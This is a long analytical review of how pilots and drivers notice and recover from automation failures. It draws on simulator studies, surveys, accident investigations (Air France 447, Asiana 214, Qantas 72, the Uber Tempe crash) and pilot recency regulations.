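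### Looking at the wrong display, or looking without understanding

A pilot may miss a mode change because they never looked at the display or because they looked and did not understand it. Accident reports are poor evidence of which happened, because an investigator who knows that a crew missed something will nearly always judge the monitoring inadequate, wherever the pilots were looking. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) cites a 1994 count with this problem, in which investigators found inadequate monitoring in 31 of 37 accidents involving the crew's actions.

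Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment that Boeing ran with NASA and with Sarter and Christopher Wickens, both then at the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters falsified the displayed autopilot mode twice and the autothrottle mode once to see whether the pilot noticed. They also made the glide slope and its indicator disappear without a warning. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

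The team reported in 2007 that pilots spent far more time looking at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than at the mode displays. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the new mode but did not work out what the aircraft would do differently, partly because of gaps in their knowledge. Both explanations, poor monitoring and poor understanding, were therefore partly right.

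The pattern makes sense on an ordinary flight. A pilot can judge from speed and altitude whether the aircraft is safe now, and on most flights the modes do what the pilot expects, so checking them seldom reveals a problem. But a wrong mode may not affect the speed or altitude until later. In the HOLD example, the airspeed is still correct when the word on the display changes.

Eye tracking is also a limited measure of awareness. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at. For example, a pilot who has just pressed a button and heard the other pilot call out the new mode may not need to read it. The 747 experiment could not capture much of that, because an experimenter played the second pilot. Jarvis notes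 that researchers have mostly studied individuals in the flying role, and rarely how crews monitor together.

### How often pilots are surprised

After a two-year review of modern flight decks, the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that highly automated aircraft often surprise their pilots and sometimes leave them dangerously confused, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. Two decades later, de Boer and Hurts (2017) measured how often pilots are surprised in *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots reported about three surprises a year each, or roughly one per 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month.

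Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours. In a typical example, a pilot programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft turned back towards the start of it. The pilot understood why within a moment.

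*Models of Automation Surprise* uses the same survey to examine why surprises happen. One theory is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that they interpret what they see through a mental picture of the situation, and keep that picture until the mismatch between the two is too large to ignore. The paper favours the second theory, based on the pilots' answers. Of those who described a surprise, 89 percent had noticed it themselves, compared with 7 percent alerted by a warning system and 5 percent by the other pilot. Fifty-nine percent said the event had not reduced their trust in the automation at all. Only 12 percent gave too much trust or complacency as a cause.

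This is weak evidence against complacency, because pilots may be reluctant to call themselves complacent, and those who are complacent are unlikely to know it. The most common explanation pilots gave was a system malfunction, which they cited for 63 percent of the events. The paper treats these answers as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems are very reliable. That may be correct, but it means the theory is supported by answers in which pilots gave a different explanation.

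The survey also can't include mode changes that nobody noticed, such as when a pilot spends five minutes in the wrong mode and leaves it by chance. The 89 percent therefore describes only how pilots discover the surprises they notice, and the true number of mismatches must be higher than three a year. The missed changes in the 747 simulator suggest that it could be much higher, but the size of the difference is unknown.

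In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a survey of 92 commercial, military and private pilots, automation surprises were among the events with the highest workload, along with system malfunctions and severe turbulence.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Poor performance after a surprise could come from a lack of skill or from the surprise itself. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) separated the two by giving pilots the same emergency twice, once announced and once unannounced (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*).

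Twenty airline pilots, with an average of 6,986 flying hours, had a briefing on recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. They then practised recovering from eight upsets in a moving simulator, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right, only minutes before the test began.

Before the announced stall, the experimenters told the pilots that something would push the aircraft into a stall when they crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said the stall exercises were over and the next part was about illusions of movement. Then, just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the thrust levers, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments. In both cases, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the experimenters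 secretly moved the trim to raise the nose.

| Measure | Announced | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who disconnected the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who kept the nose down long enough and firmly enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Pilots who used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
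| Average altitude lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. To explain this, Landman and colleagues propose that people store procedures together with the kind of situation they belong to, so a pilot who is thinking about illusions has to work out that the aircraft has stalled before the right procedure comes to mind. One participant said he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

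Half the pilots faced the surprise stall after the announced one, so they had just recovered from an identical event. They did not do significantly better than those who faced the surprise stall first. With ten pilots in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result suggests that recent practice doesn't help much if the pilot fails to recognise the situation.

The danger in this experiment was smaller than the first rows of the table suggest. Every pilot recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. The criteria were also strict, since even a pilot who lowered the nose at once failed the second one by forcefully rolling the wings level within two seconds of doing so. Part of the two-second delay must be due to the sickness question, because a pilot looking at a scale cannot see the airspeed fall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge this, though several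 pilots said the distraction resembled those on real flights.

Stress does not seem to be the explanation. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in one condition and 1.4 in the other, but their anxiety ratings and heart rates did not differ significantly. An unexpected stall in a real aircraft, such as Air France flight 447's over the Atlantic in 2009, would presumably add fear to the confusion. Pilots can learn methods for regaining composure, but according to *Recovery from startle and surprise*, researchers had tested them only in simulators.

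### Drivers who misread who has control

A car has fewer modes than an airliner, but its driver has less training and no colleague to call out mode changes. In some cars, a firm turn of the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on. The car continues at the same speed in the same lane, and a driver who has not seen the dashboard symbol change may not notice that the steering is off until the next bend.

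Drivers can also confuse the modes of a car that offers both partial (Level 2) and conditional (Level 3) automation. The car steers and follows traffic in much the same way at both levels, so the driver cannot feel the difference. Suppose the driver is watching a film at Level 3 when the car issues a takeover request. The driver takes the wheel, drives for a minute, and switches the automation back on. If only Level 2 is available on this stretch, the car will steer itself again, but the driver must now watch the road and may instead return to the film without realizing that the mode has changed.

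A driver who looks away at Level 2 may still know that the system needs supervision. Gallouin and colleagues cite an experiment by Boos and co-workers in which drivers neglected to supervise although they knew well that it was their job, partly because they trusted the system too much. Boos and co-workers distinguish such intentional violations from mode errors. A clearer display would help a driver who has mistaken the mode but would do little for one who knows the rule and ignores it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask drivers during the drive which level is active and compare the answers with where the drivers were looking.

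Silent failures are dangerous even for drivers who know exactly what their job is. In the experiment by Gallouin and colleagues, drivers had trained for each condition and knew when no request would come, but they still crashed twice as often without a request as with one. Average takeover times hardly reflected this danger. They ranged from 1.01 to 1.41 seconds across the four conditions, a difference of only 10 metres of travel at 90 km/h. Drivers who were supervising without a request took about as long to respond as those who got a request in the middle of the word game, yet they crashed much more often.

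In the trials that ended in a crash, unwarned supervisors reacted significantly later than drivers in the other three conditions. Most unwarned supervisors probably saw the hazard in good time and braked, but some took too long to decide that the car would not brake. A takeover request removes the need for that decision. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view on the test track had the same difficulty, after having much more time to form expectations about the car.

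### What an announced test leaves out

A person who takes over after a silent failure has to succeed at several things in a row:

P(success) = P(notices in time) × P(understands, having noticed) × P(acts correctly, having understood)

When a test is announced, pilots are almost certain to notice and understand the problem, so the result mostly reflects whether they can perform the recovery. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of pilots perform a recovery correctly when they know it is coming. If 80 percent would notice the problem in time without warning, and 80 percent of those would understand it, the success rate in service would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 61 percent, even though the pilots' skill is the same.

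The size of the gap depends on the event. A loud, specific warning leaves the person much less to notice and work out, so an announced test of a Level 3 takeover request may be fairly realistic, apart from the participant's readiness. If the event is a vanished glide slope or an autothrottle in HOLD, announcing the test gives away most of the answer. Even a question can give it away, since the three pilots remembered the autothrottle as soon as Sarter and Woods mentioned it.

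Failing an announced test is more informative than passing one. Half of the pilots in Landman and colleagues' study could not manage the nose-down control properly in a stall they were expecting. Surprise could not explain these failures, and the short practice session had evidently not been enough.

Unannounced tests are harder to run. Landman and colleagues had to invent a second experiment to mislead their participants, and each person can be fully surprised only once. That keeps samples small. If 10 percent of pilots would fail when surprised, a trial with 20 pilots would have a 12 percent chance of recording no failures. If 5 percent would fail, the chance would be 36 percent.

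## Accident investigations: recoveries that failed and recoveries that worked

When automation fails in service, people have to respond without warning, a situation that experimenters find hard to stage. If the failure ends in a crash, investigators can often use recorders, video and training files to reconstruct what the driver or pilot did, second by second. Official reports on three crashes describe people who had to take over from automation and failed. The step that went wrong (noticing, understanding, deciding or handling) matters because only some of these failures point to skill decay.

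### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 carrying 228 people left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, with the autopilot on. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

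| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers after 29 seconds. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet, still climbing, and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose again. |
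| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later, the warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The crew noticed the failure immediately and took over quickly by the usual measure of takeover time. Within about 11 seconds, one copilot had taken the controls and the other had identified the loss of speed data. He had also seen that the flight computers had switched to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

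The pilot flying then mishandled the aircraft, moving the stick almost from stop to stop sideways and raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, although the turbulence was only light. According to BEA's simulation, if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

Neither copilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the pilot sets a known pitch and thrust, and the crew never diagnosed the stall. The second copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. By 2:10:49, the nose had come down to about 6 degrees and the roll was under control. The continuous stall warning began two seconds later, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up instead of pushing it down.

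Some of the cockpit signals were misleading. The flight director's steering bars disappeared and came back several times. For most of the minute after 2:10:47, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so a pilot who followed them in a falling aircraft would have raised the nose. The stall warning also stopped when the angle of attack became so extreme that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

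BEA listed the crew's lack of practical training in flying manually, both at high altitude and with faulty speed readings, among the factors behind the accident. It also listed poor management of the startle effect, which left the two copilots confused and under emotional strain. Its human factors group argued that pilots can rely on memorised emergency actions only if they have rehearsed them until the anomaly triggers the actions automatically. Otherwise they first have to rebuild their understanding of the situation, which takes time and attention they may not have.

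According to their training records, both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, the pilot flying only four months earlier, so lack of practice may not fully explain the failure. The pilot flying may have forgotten the procedure in those four months, since experiments suggest that people lose procedures sooner than basic control. But surprise could also explain the failure, because the pilots Landman and colleagues tested handled an unexpected stall badly only minutes after practising the recovery.

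His poor handling is weak evidence of skill decay. He had made one landing in the previous 30 days, which is little practice even for a long-haul pilot, but landing is a different task from flying by hand in thin air at 35,000 feet. Investigators would need evidence that he could once fly by hand at that altitude before they could call the failure decay. A lack of training, which Bainbridge also warned about, fits the findings better.

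### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat and a third pilot observing.

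The aircraft lined up with the runway about 14 nautical miles out, slightly above the correct path. Air traffic control asked the crew to hold 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway. The crew then managed the descent badly and ended up too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode. But the altitude selected on the autopilot was higher than the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft started to climb.

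The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it stops controlling speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

Asiana required its crews to abandon a landing if the approach was not stable by 500 feet. At that height, the speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots, so the airspeed alone would have looked normal. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 or so it needed. The crew continued the approach. At about 200 feet they realised they were low and slow, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It crashed, and three passengers died.

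The delay between 200 and 100 feet was short, but an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute takes only about 17 seconds to cover the last 200 feet, and half of that time has passed by 100 feet. Jet engines also need several seconds to build up thrust from idle. A crew that low had to decide almost as soon as they saw the problem.

The pilots first failed to notice and understand the problem because they were not watching the speed and believed the autothrottle was controlling it. They then decided to go around too late. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. It also blamed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described well enough. The investigators attributed the poor monitoring to the pilots' expectations,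 a heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

Of the three reports, the Asiana report makes the strongest case that lack of manual practice contributed. The airline's policy emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage manual flying in ordinary service. The NTSB concluded that the pilot might have noticed the falling speed and added power if Asiana had encouraged more hand-flying before the last 1,000 feet of an approach. On this view, hand-flying matters more for maintaining the habit of checking speed and thrust than for maintaining physical skill at the controls.

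That conclusion is a reasoned judgement about what might have happened, because nobody had measured how well the pilot could fly a visual approach by hand before he joined the 777 or how much that ability had changed. He was also new to the aircraft and poorly trained on its automation, so he had probably never learned some of the skills he lacked. He was tired too. The report supports the idea that manual practice helps, but it cannot separate skill decay from these other causes.

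### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving tests killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines data from the car with video of the operator's face.

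| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 s | First detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identifies an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still no alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
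| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The system gave the operator no warning until the last fifth of a second before impact.

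An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The pedestrian was about 107 metres ahead when the system first detected her. At 19.8 metres a second, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in the simulator meta-analysis, would have travelled 54 metres before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² would have taken another 28 metres, for a total of 82. When the operator looked up, the pedestrian was only about 18 metres away, too close for the car to stop even if the operator had braked at once.

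The calculation assumes that a driver could see the pedestrian from 107 metres at night. A police officer who later drove the same car towards a stand-in saw the stand-in from 194 metres, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator did not notice the danger in time to show whether she could have managed the later steps. Some evidence suggests that she could have. Earlier in the same trip, she took manual control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and impairment from drugs or alcohol as factors, and little in the case suggests skill decay.

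The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it seems reliable. She looked down at the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the previous lap, on the same street as the crash. A television programme was streaming on her account throughout the trip.

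The phone records show that the streaming began before the car reached the public road, which suggests that she chose to watch something else from the start of the trip rather than gradually losing vigilance. Months of uneventful trips may have made that choice seem safe, which would fit the effect of repeated use described earlier. But the investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of her previous trips. Without such a review, nobody can tell whether her attention had declined over the months or had been poor from the beginning.

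The NTSB also held Uber responsible for not recognising the risk of complacency. In autumn 2017, the company had cut each test car's crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

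### Crews who lost their airspeed and kept control

A crew's failure to apply a procedure may not be the cause of a crash. To test this, BEA examined 13 earlier events in which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The events occurred at five airlines, with four of the events at Air France, and all the aircraft were flying in cloud and turbulence at between 34,000 and 39,000 feet.

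| | 13 earlier events | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected in all 13 | Disconnected |
| Loss of speed data | Up to 3 min 20 s without a break | 29 s on the left-hand display, longer on others |
| Unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign that any crew applied it | Not applied |
| Stall warning | In 9 events | Brief at first, then continuous for 54 s |
| Flight path | Altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then stalled |
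| Outcome | All stayed within safe flight limits | Crashed |

The other crews did not understand the situation much better. Four of the 13 failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. BEA also compared accounts from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Many of those crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they were seeing. Some did not think the procedure applied, because its title referred to doubtful airspeed and they were certain theirs was wrong.

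These pilots handled the aircraft better. In general, the pilot flying held the normal cruise attitude or descended, in five cases deliberately after a stall warning. Only one of the nine stall warnings followed a distinct control input. Turbulence and the change of flight control mode accounted for the rest. The pilots came through safely without understanding the problem because they kept the nose roughly where it was.

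The investigators' human factors group focused on whether a different crew would have responded the same way in the same situation. The 13 events suggest that most crews would also have missed the procedure, but that most would not have sustained the nose-up inputs. A training programme based only on the crash might concentrate on recalling the procedure, whereas the comparison suggests concentrating on the first ten seconds of handling and the response to the stall warning.

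A much less calm recovery took place in November 2003, after at least two speed probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. Both pilots moved their sticks as far as they would go, sometimes at the same time, and the nose rose as high as 13 degrees. For four minutes, the occupants felt anything from almost twice their normal weight to a force lifting them off their seats. But when the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The pilots recovered despite their crude handling because they responded to the warning in the right direction.

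BEA does not report how much the 13 crews had recently flown by hand. They flew the same kinds of long-haul aircraft as the Air France crew, so most of them probably also had little manual practice at cruising altitude. If so, lack of practice alone was not enough to cause a crash. It might still have raised the risk, since 13 recoveries in 13 events are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

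### Qantas 72

A crew also recovered from a more violent failure than lost airspeed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a Qantas A330 flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to the other systems. The autopilot disconnected at about 12:40 local time, and the crew received a series of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

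The aircraft pitched down a second time a few minutes later. According to the ATSB (2009), the crew quickly returned the aircraft to level flight. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed safely.

These pilots had been monitoring the automation for hours and faced a fault they could not diagnose in the air, but several steps were easier than on Air France 447. The dive was unmistakable. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier, so the crew were already dealing with a problem. The two other air data units still worked, so they had reliable instruments. The right response, bringing the nose back up to level, was also the obvious one, while the Air France crew had to push the nose down in an aircraft that was already falling. The first false command lasted less than two seconds, so the pilots did not have to counter it for long.

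Qantas 72 shows that pilots can respond well to a sudden upset after a long period of monitoring, but it provides little evidence about whether they would recognise a stall with unreliable instruments.

### Why crashes are a misleading sample

Investigators open a full inquiry when people die or suffer serious injuries, or nearly do. Successful takeovers seldom get more than a logbook entry. Even Qantas 72 has a detailed public report largely because so many passengers were hurt. These reports therefore overrepresent takeovers that turned out badly.

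Studying only crashes can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose 1,000 crews face the same failure, and 800 of them have not flown by hand at cruising altitude for a year. If every crew has a 1 percent chance of crashing regardless of practice, about 10 will crash, and about 8 of those will be out of practice. A lack of manual flying would then appear in about eight of the ten accident reports, although it had no effect on the risk of crashing.

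Now suppose that being out of practice doubles the risk to 2 percent. There would be 18 crashes, 16 of them (89 percent) involving crews out of practice. A researcher with a handful of reports could not tell 89 percent from 80. To estimate the effect of practice, the researcher would have to calculate

relative risk = (failures out of practice / failures in practice) ÷ (all crews out of practice / all crews in practice)

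In the second example, that is (16/2) ÷ (800/200), or 2. The first ratio can come from accident files, if there are enough of them. The second requires data on all crews who faced the same failure, including those who recovered, and investigators rarely have it.

The earlier airspeed events help, but they are also a selected group. BEA included only the 13 for which it had crew reports and recorded flight data, and left out several others it knew about. It excluded the TAM event, which had the most violent recovery mentioned in the report, because there was no crew report. The 13 crews may therefore look calmer than the crews in a complete set would.

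Uber's records show the same problem on the road. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The company listed 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its sites over about 18 months. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. If the operator had missed the parked car, the takeover would not have appeared on the list. The Tempe operator spent 26.5 seconds looking down on her first lap, and this would also have gone unnoticed if she had not crashed on the second.

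Air France 447 shows that three qualified airline pilots can fail to recognise even a prolonged stall, and the Tempe crash shows that a trained, paid supervisor cannot be relied on to keep watching the road. But neither case is enough to estimate how likely the next crew or operator is to fail.

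## Airline records and training trials: how much practice is enough

Accident files rarely show how much the crews who did not crash had flown by hand. Airlines could supply some of this information, because their flight data can show when the autopilot was on. But few of the airlines in a sample questioned by US auditors in the mid-2010s had checked their data for this.

### How much pilots fly by hand

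Senior officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that airline pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), no industry-wide analysis exists to check that estimate. The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily flying. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number of such airlines among the 81 runs from 3 to 47.

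Even if this estimated average is right, it is a poor guide to how much practice a particular pilot gets. Ten percent of a one-hour flight is six minutes, about what a hand-flown take-off and landing might take, but for a 12-hour flight it is 72 minutes, far more than a long-haul pilot is likely to fly by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, states that pilots usually control the aircraft manually only during take-off and landing. If so, the amount of manual practice a pilot gets depends much more on the number of flights than on the hours in the air.

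Two of the nine airlines restricted practice further by discouraging hand-flying under normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Simulator training did not reliably make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator too. A pilot who conducts official checks told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

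Airspace rules also limit practice. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, and airlines require the autopilot to maintain it. Pilots therefore generally need a simulator to practise hand-flying at the altitude where the Air France 447 emergency began.

It is harder to show that the lack of practice causes accidents. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, found a manual handling error in over 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. But its definition of such an error includes wrong flap settings and missed taxiways, and its examples include failing to notice that the autopilot has disconnected. Leonidov's review of 73 events in which crews lost control in flight has a similar problem. It links 41 of the events (56 percent) to manual flying, but that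 figure combines poor skill with late recognition of what the aircraft was doing.

Almost every group the working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in handling skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines usually don't collect data on those skills.

### What the recency rule counts

US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of US federal regulations. They can make all of them in an approved simulator. A pilot who has made fewer must make three more take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach in the lowest visibility in which the airline is allowed to land. The check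 pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

The rule had not changed in 2025 or in 2026 up to mid-July. Its latest amendment dates from June 2024.

A comparison with the European pilots tested by Haslbeck and colleagues shows how low the minimum is. The last column is an illustration based on one take-off per landing and a total of six minutes of hand flying across the two.

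| | Landings in 30 days | Hand-flying in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.6 | 100 min |
| Long-haul captains | 3.4 | 20 min |
| US minimum (three in 90 days) | 1 | 6 min |

At that rate, the long-haul captains would have made about ten landings in 90 days, more than three times the US minimum. Yet 7 of the 27 went outside the licensing limit when they flew an approach on basic instruments. Meeting the recency rule is therefore weak evidence that a pilot can fly accurately without automation.

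The rule also omits most of what a pilot would need in a failure. It does not count time spent flying without a flight director, hand-flying at high altitude, or diagnosing a faulty instrument. It also does not count go-arounds, which crews often fly imperfectly. The working group reports data from observers on ordinary flights showing that crews exceeded some limit, such as the maximum flap speed, in 98 percent of the go-arounds that followed an unstable approach.

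Even the landings need not all involve much hand-flying. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* requires captains of US commuter and charter flights to have made them as "sole manipulator" of the controls, but the equivalent airline rule does not contain those words.

Other rules cover some of the gaps. A 2013 FAA training rule, with compliance due by 2019, requires airline pilots to practise stalls, slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and manually flown departures and arrivals in a simulator. But Leonidov points out that the current rules do not require pilots to practise manual flying more often than at the annual proficiency check.

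### Advice without a number

In its 2022 guidance, the FAA tells airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. Relief pilots, who take over on long flights while their colleagues rest, should get regular turns at the controls. The guidance is advisory, and the FAA lists it as active.

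The FAA recommends no particular amount of practice and advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It says the captain should instead weigh the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. Its caution is reasonable, since a quota could push a tired pilot to fly by hand in heavy traffic. But an airline could follow this advice and still give its pilots very little practice, as the managers with the "low-threat" policy discovered.

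The 2016 audit recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunities to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that the rule's extra exercises would be enough.

Leonidov tries to calculate the interval from a forgetting curve:

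R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R is the pilot's skill, t the time without practice and λ the rate of forgetting. He sets the minimum acceptable skill at 80 percent of the starting level. For cognitive skills, he cites a decline of about 30 percent over four months. Those figures give

λ = −ln(0.7)/4 = 0.089 per month,

so skill would reach the minimum after ln(1/0.8)/0.089, or 2.5 months.

This happens to be close to the 90-day period in the recency rule, but the calculation is mistaken. Leonidov attributes the 30 percent decline to the 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues, who tested pilots only once and so did not measure how their skill changed over four months. The formula also makes skill fall towards zero, whereas the students retested by Wijlens and colleagues seemed to lose a little early on and then level off. The 80 percent level is also only a convention, and pilots are not known to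 fail below it.

### The pandemic groundings

The Covid-19 pandemic kept many airline pilots out of the cockpit for months, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well they flew. The groundings resemble a natural experiment in disuse, except that many pilots practised before they returned to work. According to *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, an article in the aviation magazine Flying, relief pilots on international flights had always restored their landing recency in simulators, and many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic. Their first flights back would therefore reflect both the absence and the refresher.

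Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing, are an obvious measure of handling skill because they are common enough to count, but other factors affect them too. With fewer aircraft in the sky, controllers can offer shorter routes, which can leave a crew too high. Half-empty aircraft are lighter and descend differently. An airline with fewer flights may also choose its most experienced pilots for them, which would hide some of the harm from the long absence. The rate of unstable approaches in 2020 therefore would not prove whether pilots had lost skill, even if it rose or stayed the same.

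Most unstable approaches also end safely. In the working group's data from ordinary flights, 87 percent of unstable approaches led to a landing within all limits, and another 10 percent led to a safe landing that exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Crews went around in the remaining 3 percent.

A better analysis would compare pilots who stopped flying with colleagues at the same airline who kept flying:

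effect of absence = (rate after − rate before) for grounded pilots − (rate after − rate before) for those who kept flying

Changes in traffic and aircraft weight would then largely cancel out, provided both groups flew similar routes. The result would still include the benefit of the simulator sessions. To isolate the effect of the absence, researchers would need to test pilots before any refresher, which they could do in a simulator. The FAA study by Lubold and colleagues, which included pilots who had been away for up to two years, comes closer to this but had only eight pilots in each group.

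### Practising for events that nobody announces

Pilots can fly by hand often without practising the skills they need. In Gillen's test of 30 airline pilots, published in 2010, 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the pilots' average scores on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Some may have exaggerated how much they practised, but if their reports were accurate, their everyday hand-flying had not prepared them to fly without the usual displays, perhaps because they normally flew with a flight director.

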